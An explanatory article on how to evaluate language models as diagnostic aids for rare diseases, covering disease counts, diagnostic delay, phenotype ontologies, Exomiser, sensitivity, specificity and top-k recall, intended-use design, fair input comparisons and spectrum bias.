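# How to evaluate language models as diagnosticians of rare diseases

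## Rare diseases, diagnostic models and the basic measures of a test

A rare disease affects only a small share of a population. The European Union sets the limit at 1 person in 2,000, and the United States at 200,000 people nationwide. Most of these diseases are so uncommon that most doctors will never see a case, and many patients wait years for a diagnosis. Researchers have therefore begun to test language models as diagnostic aids. A language model is a program, like the ones behind ChatGPT, that is trained on very large amounts of text and produces text in reply to text. In *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025) found 36 earlier publications that had measured how well such models suggest diagnoses, in rare diseases and in medicine generally. These publications used between 6 and 9,681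 cases, and half used 78 or fewer.

### How many diseases, how many patients

The number of rare diseases depends on how one defines a single disease. Orphanet, a European network, has kept an inventory of them since 1997. *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases* (Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues, 2026) reports 6,527 diseases in the July 2025 release. To be included, a disease needs a well-defined clinical picture, a prevalence of at most 1 in 2,000, and at least two unrelated patients described in the literature, or two from one family if the genetic cause is clear.

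Other lists have more than 10,000 entries. One belongs to the National Organization for Rare Disorders, a US patient organisation, and draws on both Orphanet and Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man (OMIM), according to *Reframing AI for Rare Disease Recognition*. OMIM catalogues links between genes and the conditions they cause, so it often splits what a doctor would call one disease into several entries. For example, harmful variants in any of at least 22 genes can cause Bardet-Biedl syndrome, and OMIM has a separate entry for "Bardet-Biedl syndrome 14". Lucano and colleagues object that merged lists can count the same disease several times. That objection seems right for public health, though they grant that a laboratory looking for the faulty gene needs the finer division. Testing diagnostic software raises the same problem, because someone has to decide whether "Bardet-Biedl syndrome"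 is a correct answer when the patient's record says "Bardet-Biedl syndrome 14".

In *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019) added up prevalence data for 3,585 diseases and estimated that 3.5 to 5.9% of the world's population, or 263 to 446 million people, have a rare disease. The true number is probably higher, because they left out rare cancers, infections and poisonings, which epidemiologists count by new cases, and had no usable figure for about a third of the remaining diseases. Lucano and colleagues now estimate 329 to 624 million. About 72% of rare diseases are genetic, and about 70% begin only in childhood.

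Those patients are very unevenly spread across the diseases. In the 2019 analysis, 84.5% of diseases affected fewer than one person in a million, while 149 diseases accounted for roughly four-fifths of all patients. A family doctor with 2,000 patients has a one-in-500 chance of having any patient with a given one-in-a-million disease. A set of test cases spread evenly over hundreds of diseases will therefore have a very different mix of diseases from the one a hospital sees.

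### The path to a diagnosis

In *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*, Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024) surveyed 6,507 people in 41 European countries, all of them patients with a confirmed diagnosis or close relatives of such patients. The average time from first symptoms to diagnosis was 4.7 years, but the median was only 9 months. The average is much higher because a quarter of patients waited more than five years. Papers on diagnostic software tend to quote a figure closer to the average, such as the five to seven years given by Reese and colleagues.

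Patients saw a doctor within about five months on average, so nearly all of the delay arose after they had asked for help. Some 22% consulted eight or more professionals, and 73% had at least one misdiagnosis, which Faye and colleagues define to include symptoms that doctors neglected or attributed to psychological causes. The survey recruited through patient organisations and social media, which may have favoured people with bad experiences, but it also left out everyone who never got a diagnosis. *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region*, an Italian analysis of 7,909 patients, reports a mean delay of the same order of magnitude, 3.4 years, with 46% waiting more than one year.

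When a doctor, often a clinical geneticist, suspects a rare disease, they write down the patient's phenotype, meaning the observable signs, symptoms and test abnormalities. Many clinics make these descriptions comparable by using terms from a standard vocabulary, the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), which had over 13,000 terms in April 2023, according to *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases*. The terms form a hierarchy in which "focal-onset seizure", for example, is a kind of "seizure". The ontology's curators also attach terms to diseases, and Gargano, Matentzoglu and colleagues (2023), in *The Human Phenotype Ontology in 2024*, report such profiles for over 8,100 rare diseases. A computer can then compare a patient's list of terms with every disease's list.

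The next step is usually sequencing. Exome sequencing reads the parts of the DNA that code for proteins, and genome sequencing reads the non-coding parts as well. The laboratory produces a file of variants, which are the places where the patient's DNA differs from a reference sequence. The file often lists thousands of variants, nearly all harmless, and the diagnosis depends on finding the one or two that cause the disease.

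Often nobody can identify a patient's rare disease. France's national genome programme found a cause in 3,895 of 12,737 patients, or 30.6%, according to *PFMG2025*. *From Single Cells to Diagnosis*, a review, gives yields of 20 to 25% for routine practice and 30 to 35% for study groups selected for strong suspicion of a rare disease. *Multiple molecular diagnoses identified through genome sequencing* reports yields as high as 56% and attributes the variation to which patients a study admits. These figures are for a single kind of test, and some patients are diagnosed another way. Even so, *Solving the unsolved rare diseases in Europe* (Graessner, Zurek and colleagues, 2021) estimates that around half of all patients with a rare disease remain undiagnosed, and Lucano and colleagues cite the same proportion as an upper figure from expert centres. Accuracy studies tend to exclude these patients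 because they need a settled diagnosis to score answers against.

### What the software receives and returns

Software for this work existed well before language models. The best-known program is Exomiser, which has been free since 2014, and *Phenotype-aware prioritisation of rare Mendelian disease variants* describes how it works. The user supplies the patient's variant file and phenotype terms. Exomiser first discards variants that are too common, have no likely effect on a protein or do not fit the expected pattern of inheritance. It gives each remaining variant a variant score, which is higher for variants that are rarer or that prediction programs rate as more harmful. Then it gives the variant's gene a phenotype score, based on how closely the patient's terms match those for human diseases linked to that gene, for mice and zebrafish with a fault in the equivalent gene, and for disorders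 linked to genes whose proteins interact with its own. Because the terms are arranged in a hierarchy, a near match can still get partial credit. Exomiser combines the two scores and ranks the candidates.

Exomiser's accuracy depends heavily on the phenotype terms. *An Improved Phenotype-Driven Tool for Rare Mendelian Variant Prioritization* describes a trial on the exomes of 134 patients with rare retinal diseases and a known genetic cause. Exomiser ranked the right variant first for 74% of the patients when it had both the phenotype terms and the DNA data, and for 3% when it had the DNA data alone. It can also use phenotype terms without DNA data to rank diseases instead of variants.

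Researchers choose what text to give a language model about a patient. Reese and colleagues generated theirs from a template that listed the patient's sex and the age at onset and at last examination, followed by the phenotype terms that doctors had observed and those they had looked for and not found. Each case had 16 terms on average. The model had to return a ranked list of disease names. Other researchers give the model a doctor's free-text notes or a case vignette, which is a written summary of a patient prepared for teaching, publication or testing.

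*An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, in which a language model directs more than 40 tools, including literature search, a search for similar past cases, and Exomiser. It accepts free text, phenotype terms, a variant file or any mixture of these, and returns a ranked list of diseases with reasons and references. On 168 patients from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 39.9% of cases when given only phenotype terms and in 69.1% when also given exome data. An accuracy figure for a language model therefore means little without a description of the data the model was given.

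Exomiser looks diseases up in a curated database, whereas a language model without tools has only what it learned in training. *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (2025) tested six models on this knowledge by asking for the typical features and causal genes of 10,892 Orphanet entries. The best model recovered over 60% of the gene links, but recall of the curated features was generally low. Even so, a conventional ranking program performed almost as well with the models' imperfect disease profiles as with expert-made ones. Many of the features that did not match exactly were evidently close enough to be useful.

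### Sensitivity and specificity

Medicine has established methods for judging a test, and they apply to language models with some adjustment. The index test is the test under evaluation. For a language model, this is a named version with its prompt, settings and tools, and changing any of these makes a different index test. The reference standard is the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the disease, often a confirmed genetic finding. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* describes the usual design, in which researchers apply both the index test and the reference standard to the same people, some with the disease and some without, and compare the results.

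The comparison fits in a table with two rows and two columns. *Biostatistics*, an article on reading such tables, uses the example of the Folin-Wu test, an old blood sugar test for diabetes that two researchers tried on 70 diabetic patients and 510 presumably healthy people.

| | Diabetes | No diabetes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 56 (true positives) | 49 (false positives) | 105 |
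| Test negative | 14 (false negatives) | 461 (true negatives) | 475 |
| Total | 70 | 510 | 580 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 56 of 70, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test does not flag, here 461 of 510, or about 90%. Each is calculated from only one column, so a study has to report both. A test that came out positive for everybody would have a sensitivity of 100%, but it would be useless because its specificity would be zero.

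*Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* points out that in a study of this kind, the researchers fix the share of people with the disease when they choose whom to test. Here the column totals put that share at 70 of 580, or 12%, far above the prevalence of a rare disease in any population. Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on this share, but the positive predictive value does. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, which is 56 of 105 here.

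### Top-k recall

A language model that returns a ranked list of diagnoses doesn't give a positive or negative result, so researchers usually report top-k recall, which is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the model's first k suggestions. If the correct diagnoses for four of five patients rank first, first, third and seventh, and the fifth patient's is not on the list, top-1 recall is 40% (2 of 5), top-3 recall is 60% and top-10 recall is 80%. Recall never falls as k grows, so two recall figures are comparable only at the same k.

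Reese and colleagues ran seven language models and Exomiser on 5,213 published cases covering 378 genetic diseases, using phenotype terms but no DNA data. The best language model was o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024.

| | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
| Exomiser, phenotype terms only | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |

This is a fair comparison of two programs on the same cases, and the older software clearly won. In a two-by-two table, a top-10 recall of 36.8% means about 1,918 successes and 3,295 failures.

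| | Has a rare disease | Has no rare disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis in the first ten | about 1,918 | nobody tested |
| Correct diagnosis not in the first ten | about 3,295 | nobody tested |
| Total | 5,213 | 0 |

Every case sits in the left-hand column. Top-k recall is similar to sensitivity, but specificity can't be calculated without anyone in the right-hand column. A model with good recall may still raise many false alarms. A model told to list ten rare diseases can do so just as fluently for a tired but healthy patient, and if any such list counted as a positive result, the model would flag everybody. Even a success at k = 10 can include nine wrong diagnoses, each of which might lead to another test.

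The cases can still act as controls for one another. A patient with Bardet-Biedl syndrome does not have the other 377 diseases, so researchers could count how often a model wrongly proposes each of them. This would show how well the model tells one rare genetic disease from another, which is much of what a genetics clinic needs once it is confident that a patient has one. It would not show how well the model recognizes that a patient has no rare disease, which matters more to a family doctor because most of their patients don't have one.

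Even within the left-hand column, the published figures are hard to reconcile. For a k of ten, Reese and colleagues compare their own 36.8% with roughly 12 to 14% in a study that required models to name the responsible gene, and 81 to 89% in one that used 63 textbook-like descriptions. The results differ by about sixfold or more for much the same kind of software. But the studies used different cases, inputs and rules for scoring an answer as correct, so it is unclear how much of the gap, if any, is due to the models.

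## Fixing the intended use, the inputs and the competing software

A study of a diagnostic model should begin with one sentence stating who will use the model, on which patients, at what point in their care, and what happens after it answers. It might read, "A clinical geneticist gives the model the referral letter and clinic notes of a child who has not yet had any sequencing, and reads its first five suggestions before choosing a test." Most later decisions follow from that sentence. In this example, the researchers need newly referred children, text written before any sequencing, a score based on the first five suggestions (k = 5), and a comparison with whatever the geneticist uses today.

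Without such a sentence, an accuracy figure is hard to interpret, because the same software can score very differently in different uses. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes how researchers gave o3 Deep Research the phenotype terms and filtered variant lists of patients who had already had sequencing. The model named the right gene and variant in both of two runs for 48 of 51 patients with a known diagnosis (94%). It led to 18 diagnoses among 376 patients whom specialists had failed to diagnose (4.8%). The purpose was to reopen unsolved cases, so only the 4.8% measures performance in the intended use.

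The point in a patient's care at which a model is used matters almost as much. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, tested their model RaDaR on published case reports cut short at one of two places. The correct disease was among the model's first five suggestions in 42.53% of cases when the text stopped before any diagnostic tests, and in 70.34% when it stopped just before the final diagnosis. The higher figure would badly mislead a hospital that wanted help at the first appointment.

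### Four uses

| Use | Patients | Costly error | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging records to raise suspicion | Everyone in a record system, nearly all without a rare disease | False alarms that use up specialists' time | Positive predictive value, reported with sensitivity |
| Listing diagnoses once a doctor suspects a rare disease | Patients referred to a specialist | A list without the correct disease | Top-k recall, where k is the number of suggestions the doctor will read |
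| Reanalysing unsolved sequenced cases | Patients whose sequencing gave no diagnosis | Plausible wrong leads, each needing expert review | Confirmed new diagnoses per 100 cases, and leads reviewed per diagnosis |
| Patients asking for themselves | Anyone with symptoms | Needless alarm or false reassurance | Share of people who take the right next step |

Flagging software searches the records of people whom nobody yet suspects of having a rare disease. ThinkRare, an algorithm at the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario, looks for children who may need a referral. Its purpose, as quoted in Spichak (2026), is to find patients who are "lost in the system". *RESCUE* (Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of language-model agents that searches a hospital's entire record system for patients who should have exome or genome sequencing.

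False alarms are the main worry here because almost everybody in the records is unaffected. *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding* reports a test of MendelScan, which applies a separate algorithm for each of 34 diseases to coded health records. The median specificity was 99.9966%, which still means 34 false alarms per million unaffected people for a single disease. The median sensitivity was 3.8%. Missing nearly every patient to keep false alarms low may be tolerable in a search of millions of records, but it would be absurd in a genetics clinic.

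*Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models* (2026) covers a slightly later moment, the choice of specialty when a patient arrives. The researchers removed findings that a first visit could not have produced, as the intended use requires. The best of 14 models chose an acceptable specialty in 71.4% of cases. But every case was a rare disease, whereas most patients at a real reception desk have common ones, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model would send them to the wrong clinic.

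Listing candidate diseases begins once a doctor suspects a rare disease. Shyr, Cassini and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network*, tested models on patients referred to a US programme for people whom other doctors could not diagnose. These patients' records can be less complete and less orderly than a published vignette. The worst result is a list without the correct disease, since the doctor may then investigate other diseases instead. Top-k recall directly measures how often the list includes the correct disease, provided that k matches the number of diseases the doctor will read. Chen and colleagues chose five as a compromise between covering the alternatives and keeping the list short.

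They also examined timing by running RaDaR on the successive visits of 113 patients at two Beijing hospitals. In 61% of cases it listed the final diagnosis before the doctors had recorded any suspicion of it, and the average lead over all patients was 1.62 visits, or just under two months. Lead time is a good measure for the purpose, but a list of up to ten diseases at every visit gives a model many chances to be right. All 113 patients also had a rare disease, so the result doesn't show how many pointless tests the other suggestions would have caused.

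A doctor who intends to act on the first suggestion alone needs a stricter measure. Suppose a clinic wants to order a confirmatory test straight away for the 10% of patients about whom the model is most confident, and wants the model to be right about at least half of them. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a quick check of whether this is possible. If a model's first suggestion is right in a share p of all cases and the clinic acts on a share c of them, at most p/c of those it acts on can be right, however good the model's confidence scores are. For diseases affecting fewer than 1 person in 100,000, p was at most 4.6% across eight small models that a hospital could run on its own computers. The best of the eight would be right about 46 of 1,000 such patients. Even if all 46 were among the 100 selected for testing, the model would be right about fewer than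 half of that group, so the clinic would need a better model or a lower target.

Reanalysis covers cases that sequencing has already failed to diagnose, and yields are low because specialists have solved the easier ones. In the project that OpenAI describes, the yield ranged from 1% among children who had died suddenly to 13% among young people with early psychosis, although that group had only 15 patients. At least two reviewers assessed each candidate, and a certified laboratory had to confirm a finding before it counted as a diagnosis, so the 18 diagnoses are solid. However, the researchers did not measure the workload from false leads, and the value of the method depends on it. Reviewing 40 leads to make 18 diagnoses would be well worth the effort, but reviewing 1,000 might take more expert time than a hospital has.

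Patients who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms are the least selected group. Most have no rare disease, and they describe their symptoms in everyday words. According to Reese and colleagues, Flaharty and colleagues compared medical and lay descriptions of 63 genetic conditions. But top-k recall is a poor measure for this use even with lay wording, because a correct name helps only if the person then sees the right doctor, and a wrong one can cause months of worry. It would be better to record what people do after using the chatbot and compare it with what they do after an ordinary web search. Results from another use can't replace such a study, and OpenAI states that its reanalysis project is not evidence that patients should use its models to diagnose disease.

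### Replacement, triage and add-on

The intended use must also specify the model's role relative to the tests a clinic already has. *Comparative accuracy* (Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes three roles. A replacement takes the place of an existing test. A triage test comes before the existing test and determines who needs it, as the Ottawa ankle rules do for X-rays of injured ankles. An add-on comes after the existing tests, often only for patients still without an answer. *Targeted test evaluation* adds tests that open a new pathway, such as a new screening programme. Flagging software opens such a pathway wherever nobody currently searches the records.

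Which numbers matter depends on the model's role. Suppose Exomiser and a language model each list ten diseases for each of 200 patients with a confirmed diagnosis.

| | Exomiser lists the correct disease | Exomiser misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model lists the correct disease | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| Model misses it | 25 | 65 | 90 |
| Total | 95 | 105 | 200 |

As a replacement for Exomiser, the model has the higher recall, at 55% against 47.5%. It finds the diagnosis for 40 patients whom Exomiser missed but misses 25 whom Exomiser got right. The model's value as an add-on depends on how many it finds of the 105 patients whom Exomiser missed, and hardly at all on its own recall. It finds 40 of them, which raises the combined recall to 67.5%. A model with lower recall than Exomiser could still be a valuable add-on if it made different mistakes.

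*Addressing the need for economic modelling* recommends that studies of several tests state how they combine the results. The combined figure of 67.5% is based on an "OR" rule, under which a success on either list counts. Because this gives the doctor up to 20 names to read, the fair comparison is with the first 20 names from Exomiser alone, which would also contain more correct answers than its first ten.

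Evaluating a model for triage requires different patients as well as different numbers. If a clinic used the model to decide who gets sequenced, the serious error would be to turn away somebody whom sequencing would have diagnosed. Bossuyt and colleagues point out that researchers can find these patients by applying the reference standard only to people with a negative triage result and a positive result on the existing test. They also warn that a triage test belongs at the start of the pathway, so a study confined to patients whom the existing tests had missed would recruit the wrong people.

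Those are the right patients for evaluating an add-on. A study can enrol only patients with a negative result on the existing test, verify only the add-on's positive results, and count the extra true and false positives. The reanalysis of 376 unsolved cases has roughly this form. It can't measure sensitivity, because nobody knows how many of the other 358 patients have a findable cause. It also tested no competing software. Knowledge of genes grows every year, so ordinary software rerun on the same day might also have found some of the 18 diagnoses. Seven of them were already on record elsewhere but missing from the files the team reviewed.

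### The benchmark that Exomiser won

For listing, the obvious competitor is the software that genetics clinics already use. In the largest published comparison, by Reese and colleagues, Exomiser ranked the correct disease first in 35.5% of 5,213 cases and the best language model, o1-preview, did so in 23.6%, a difference of about 620 patients. The cases came from 726 publications and covered 378 diseases. Each case was stored as a phenopacket, a standard file format for one patient's findings. Both kinds of software received phenotype terms from these files but no DNA data. Reese and colleagues matched every answer to a disease ontology by computer, so they did not have to judge thousands of free-text replies.

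The three models specialised for medicine did worse than all four general ones. Meditron3-70B reached 19%, and MedFound-176B only 0.1%. MedFound probably scored so low because it couldn't do the task in the form given. Its developers had described a version tuned for diagnosis, but Reese and colleagues could not obtain it.

The result is sound for the models tested, but those models are old. o1-preview was 17 months old when Reese and colleagues published their final version in February 2026. RaDaR, a newer model, has 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which makes it small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. Chen and colleagues built it by training an existing general model on 49,170 published case reports and 104,666 synthetic cases.

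They made the synthetic cases because many rare diseases have few or no published reports. For each disease, they drew phenotypes from its Orphanet profile, choosing common ones more often. They replaced a few terms with broader ones, swapped in some misleading features from similar diseases, and sometimes dropped part of the list to imitate incomplete notes. GPT-4o then wrote a case narrative without being given the name of the disease, and corrected obvious errors once it was given the name. Adding synthetic cases to the training data for a smaller version of the model raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points for diseases with no real training cases.

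Chen and colleagues report that RaDaR reached a top-5 recall of 48.17% on the Reese cases, higher than Exomiser and every other system they tested. This is clearly higher than o1-preview's top-5 recall, which must lie between its top-3 recall of 31.2% and its top-10 recall of 36.8%. The Reese cases are published, and some may have been in RaDaR's training text.

RaDaR's win over Exomiser is much less secure. In Reese and colleagues' run, Exomiser had a top-3 recall of 46.3% and a top-10 recall of 58.5%. Correct answers usually become rarer further down a list. If they did here, ranks four and five accounted for at least two-sevenths of the 12.2 points between those figures, so Exomiser's top-5 recall was at least 49.8%. RaDaR therefore beat Exomiser in Chen and colleagues' run, but would probably have lost narrowly to it in Reese and colleagues' run, if both teams scored answers the same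 way.

Other teams' results for Exomiser vary too. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also uses the collection of 5,213 phenopackets, but reports a top-1 recall of 27.0% for Exomiser, not 35.5%. Jiang and colleagues used an enlarged collection and found 13.3% on diseases affecting fewer than 1 person in 100,000. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large 2026 model, reached 22.4% on the same group. But Jiang and colleagues treat Exomiser as a program that ranks genes, which makes a disease-level score hard to compare. Their own simple program, which measures the overlap between a patient's terms and each disease's profile, reached 25.6%, and its lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro was small enough to be chance. Whether conventional software beats language models on these cases therefore depends on which conventional program is tested.

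In all four comparisons, the winning program was linked to the researchers. Exomiser comes from the Monarch Initiative, which is among the affiliations of Reese and colleagues, and the other three teams built the winning programs themselves. The researchers need not have acted in bad faith, since people know best how to run their own software. Chen and colleagues, for instance, also report that RaDaR beat DeepRare, the tool-using system of Zhao and colleagues, by 21 to 35 percentage points at three hospitals, but they had to run DeepRare without one of its search tools and with a reduced library of past cases. Researchers can guard against such problems by asking each competitor's developers to approve the version and settings in advance.

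### How the input can decide the winner

Chen and colleagues gave RaDaR the records of patients from three Chinese hospitals twice, once as full text and once as phenotype terms only.

| Hospital | Patients | Top-5 recall, full text | Top-5 recall, phenotype terms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union Medical College Hospital | 211 | 66.92% | 35.07% |
| Xuanwu Hospital | 35 | 72.57% | 28.57% |
| Xijing Hospital | 27 | 84.07% | 55.56% |

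Two of the groups are small, but the drop is about 30 points or more in each. The model and the patients were the same, so the change in input alone explains the drop.

Yang and colleagues show that such a change can reverse the order of two systems. On the phenopackets, their 70-billion-parameter model, RareSeek-R1, ranked the correct disease first in 21.0% of cases when given only phenotype terms and no access to a database, compared with 27.0% for Exomiser. On the full hospital notes of 283 patients from hospitals that had supplied no training data, RareSeek-R1 reached 71.9%, compared with 4.6% for Exomiser. Exomiser cannot read notes, so the researchers used the program PhenoTagger to extract phenotype terms from them.

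Much of Exomiser's drop in accuracy came from those terms. In a larger set of records, Yang and colleagues counted how many extracted terms matched the known profile of the patient's disease. Even among the 263 patients with more than four matching terms, only about 14% of all extracted terms matched. Exomiser listed the correct disease among its first five for 13.4% of these patients when given all the extracted terms, and for 42.7% when given only the matching ones. RareSeek-R1 reached 84.0% with the full notes and 73.4% with the matching terms. The 42.7% overestimates how well Exomiser would do in normal use, because one has to know the diagnosis to tell which terms match. If a geneticist chose the terms by hand, Exomiser would probably score between 13.4% and 42.7%.

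Notes also contain evidence that the Human Phenotype Ontology has no term for. Yang and colleagues mention treatment with sildenafil, which suggests pulmonary arterial hypertension. In the model's written reasoning for its correct answers, they found that a median of 23.1% of the features cited did not map to the ontology. About half of these were imaging findings and medical procedures.

Some of the remaining advantage of full text may come from signs of what the doctors already suspected. For the hospital comparison, Chen and colleagues cut each record just before the first explicit mention of the diagnosis. But a doctor who suspects cat-scratch disease may order an antibody test for *Bartonella henselae*, the bacterium that causes it, before writing the name down. A model could in principle pick up that suspicion from the full text but not from a list of phenotypes. In their study of successive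 visits, they used a stricter rule, counting such an order as a sign of suspicion and cutting the text before it.

Leaving out DNA data also puts Exomiser at a disadvantage, because it normally takes a variant file together with phenotype terms. Reese and colleagues cite a result on 4,877 diagnosed patients from the UK's 100,000 Genomes Project, in which Exomiser with both inputs ranked the correct gene first in 82.6% of cases. Zhao and colleagues gave both kinds of data to Exomiser and DeepRare for 168 patients, and DeepRare scored 69.1% and Exomiser 55.9%. This comparison is much closer to a fair test of the two programs as a genetics clinic would use them.

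An evaluation can also give a language model too much information. Yang and colleagues report 73.4% for RareSeek-R1 on the phenopackets when it had phenotype terms, genetic findings and a database of links between variants and diseases. But a phenopacket records the causal variant that earlier investigators identified. Finding that variant among thousands is most of the work in a real case, and RareSeek-R1 did not have to do it. Exomiser had only the phenotype terms, because the raw variant files were unavailable.

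### A fair comparison

A fair design gives each system the kind of input it would normally use, drawn from the same patient at the same moment. For example, researchers might freeze the record at the end of the first genetics appointment. A geneticist who does not know the eventual diagnosis then selects phenotype terms for Exomiser, as they would in practice, and the language model gets the notes. If sequencing results are already back, both systems also get the same variant file. Each system returns the same number of diseases, and a scorer who can't see which system produced which list marks both against the same diagnosis.

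This comparison shows which system would help the clinic more, but not why. Two further runs on the same patients help to explain the result. One gives the language model the geneticist's terms, and the other gives Exomiser automatically extracted terms. Invented top-5 figures show how to interpret these runs.

| | Notes, or terms extracted from them by software | Terms chosen by the geneticist |
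|---|---|---|
| Language model | 60% (reads the notes) | 35% |
| Exomiser | 15% (uses the extracted terms) | 45% |

When each system gets its natural input, the model scores 60% and Exomiser 45%. Given the same terms, Exomiser scores 45% and the model 35%, so Exomiser makes better use of the same information. The model's lead on natural inputs comes from what the notes contain beyond the terms. Exomiser's score rises from 15% to 45% only with the geneticist's work, so the study should record how many minutes that work takes per patient.

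Researchers who favour phenotype-only input can argue that it isolates reasoning, because both systems receive identical facts and neither benefits from a better-written record or from clues in the notes about what the doctors suspected. This is a good argument for using such input to measure how well a model connects findings to diseases. Even then, the isolation is imperfect, because the terms come from the same vocabulary as the disease profiles that Exomiser uses, while a language model has to work with a format that few doctors write in.

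Testing models on full text reflects how they would be used, since doctors write notes and a model that reads them saves somebody the job of coding them as phenotype terms. A hospital choosing software should usually test on full text, because patients benefit from the whole process and not from reasoning in isolation. The exception is a clinic whose geneticists already record careful phenotype terms for every patient. There the terms are also a natural input, and a comparison like that of Reese and colleagues, repeated with current models and with DNA data where the clinic has them, would be close to the right study.

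## Choosing cases that resemble the patients the model will meet

Most researchers test models on the cases that are easiest to get, which are published reports or old hospital records with a known diagnosis. These cases can differ greatly from the patients who come to a clinic, and the difference can change a model's measured accuracy by tens of percentage points.

### From a sick person to a test case

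People with rare diseases go through several stages of selection before they become test cases, and the first is referral to a specialist. Doctors refer patients with severe or striking signs sooner, so patients at a genetics clinic are often easier to diagnose than those a family doctor sees. But the most specialised centres receive patients whom several other doctors have failed to diagnose, and these are harder. So testing a model on cases from a centre such as the Undiagnosed Diseases Network would probably underestimate how well it does in an ordinary genetics clinic.

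The next filter keeps only patients who have been diagnosed, which almost certainly makes the test cases easier. Doctors tend to solve the cases with clear signs, a well-known gene and a thorough record, and a language model probably does best on the same cases.

Published cases can be easier or harder to diagnose than those a model will meet in practice. Zhao and colleagues regard cases from the literature as fairly easy because they are typical and well documented. But once a disease is well known, journals have little reason to print another ordinary case, so later reports favour unusual ones. *NSIDDx* (2026), which tests a diagnostic program on 3,562 published case reports, treats them as a sample of uncommon presentations.

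A case written up after the diagnosis is easier to diagnose because the author knows which findings mattered. The report might mention a cousin with the same eye disease and leave out a sore knee, while a doctor seeing the patient for the first time has to consider both.

Finally, people who build benchmarks usually prefer clean cases. One set that Zhao and colleagues used, from the data-sharing site MyGene2, includes only patients with a single candidate gene and a disease that has an OMIM entry. *NSIDDx* isolates the effect of such a choice by drawing two samples from the same collection, one of 500 random cases and one of 250 cases whose diagnosis exactly matches a name in a disease database. It describes the matching cases as an upper bound for automated diagnosis, because each of those diseases is sure to have an entry and a list of typical features.

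Some benchmark builders want hard cases instead. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Gupta, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) took its cases from the 176 episodes of *House M.D.*, a television drama about a diagnostician. The four models tested named the right disease in 16 to 39% of cases. The scriptwriters chose diseases that would baffle a team of experts for most of an episode, so the models would probably score higher on real patients.

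### Spectrum bias and the case-control design

In 1978, David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described how a study that includes too narrow a range of people, with or without the disease, can misrepresent how a test performs in practice. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) summarise this point in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. The problem is usually called spectrum bias, but Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" because a test really does perform differently in different groups.

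The effect arises because disease is often a matter of degree and tests make errors. A test mostly misclassifies people near the borderline, so its accuracy depends on how many of them the study includes. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test evaluated at an antenatal clinic. The women there are mostly either well into pregnancy or friends and relatives who are not pregnant, so the test looks better than it would in the wider community, where some women are only days pregnant. A diagnostic model likewise looks better when the study includes few borderline cases. A teenager with Bardet-Biedl syndrome may have extra toes, obesity, kidney disease and failing eyesight, which together strongly suggest the diagnosis, whereas a toddler with the syndrome may have only the extra toes and some excess weight.

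Spectrum bias is at its worst in case-control studies, in which researchers recruit people with the disease from one place and people without it from another. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the two groups as the "sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". The sickest patients inflate sensitivity, and the healthiest controls inflate specificity. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of an invented test for bacterial infection. In a case-control study with 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In the general population they are 72% and 92%. If 10% of a doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, a doctor relying on the case-control figures would expect 78% of patients who test positive to be infected, but with the general-population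 figures only 50% would be.

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, measured how study design affects estimates of a test's accuracy. They took 218 evaluations from 184 studies and compared evaluations of the same test that had different designs. Their measure was the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. The ratio was 3.0 times as high in case-control studies as in studies of ordinary clinical patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5), the largest design effect they reported.

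Tripling a test's diagnostic odds ratio exaggerates its sensitivity and specificity by much less than a factor of three. Suppose a test has a true sensitivity and specificity of 80%. The odds of a positive result are 4 to 1 in people with the disease and 1 to 4 in people without it, so the diagnostic odds ratio is 16. Tripling it to 48 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 87%. An error of seven percentage points on each is still serious. The 3.0 is also an average over many kinds of test, and the odds ratio in the invented infection test is about 35 times too high.

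Most studies of language models have no control group, so dividing a model's recall by three would not correct it. Their cases may still be unusually clear, though, which is half of the problem. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* reports consistent evidence that case-control design, disease severity and patients' demographic features affect measured accuracy, and that these effects are generally stronger for sensitivity than for specificity. Top-k recall is the counterpart of sensitivity, so the same factors probably affect it too.

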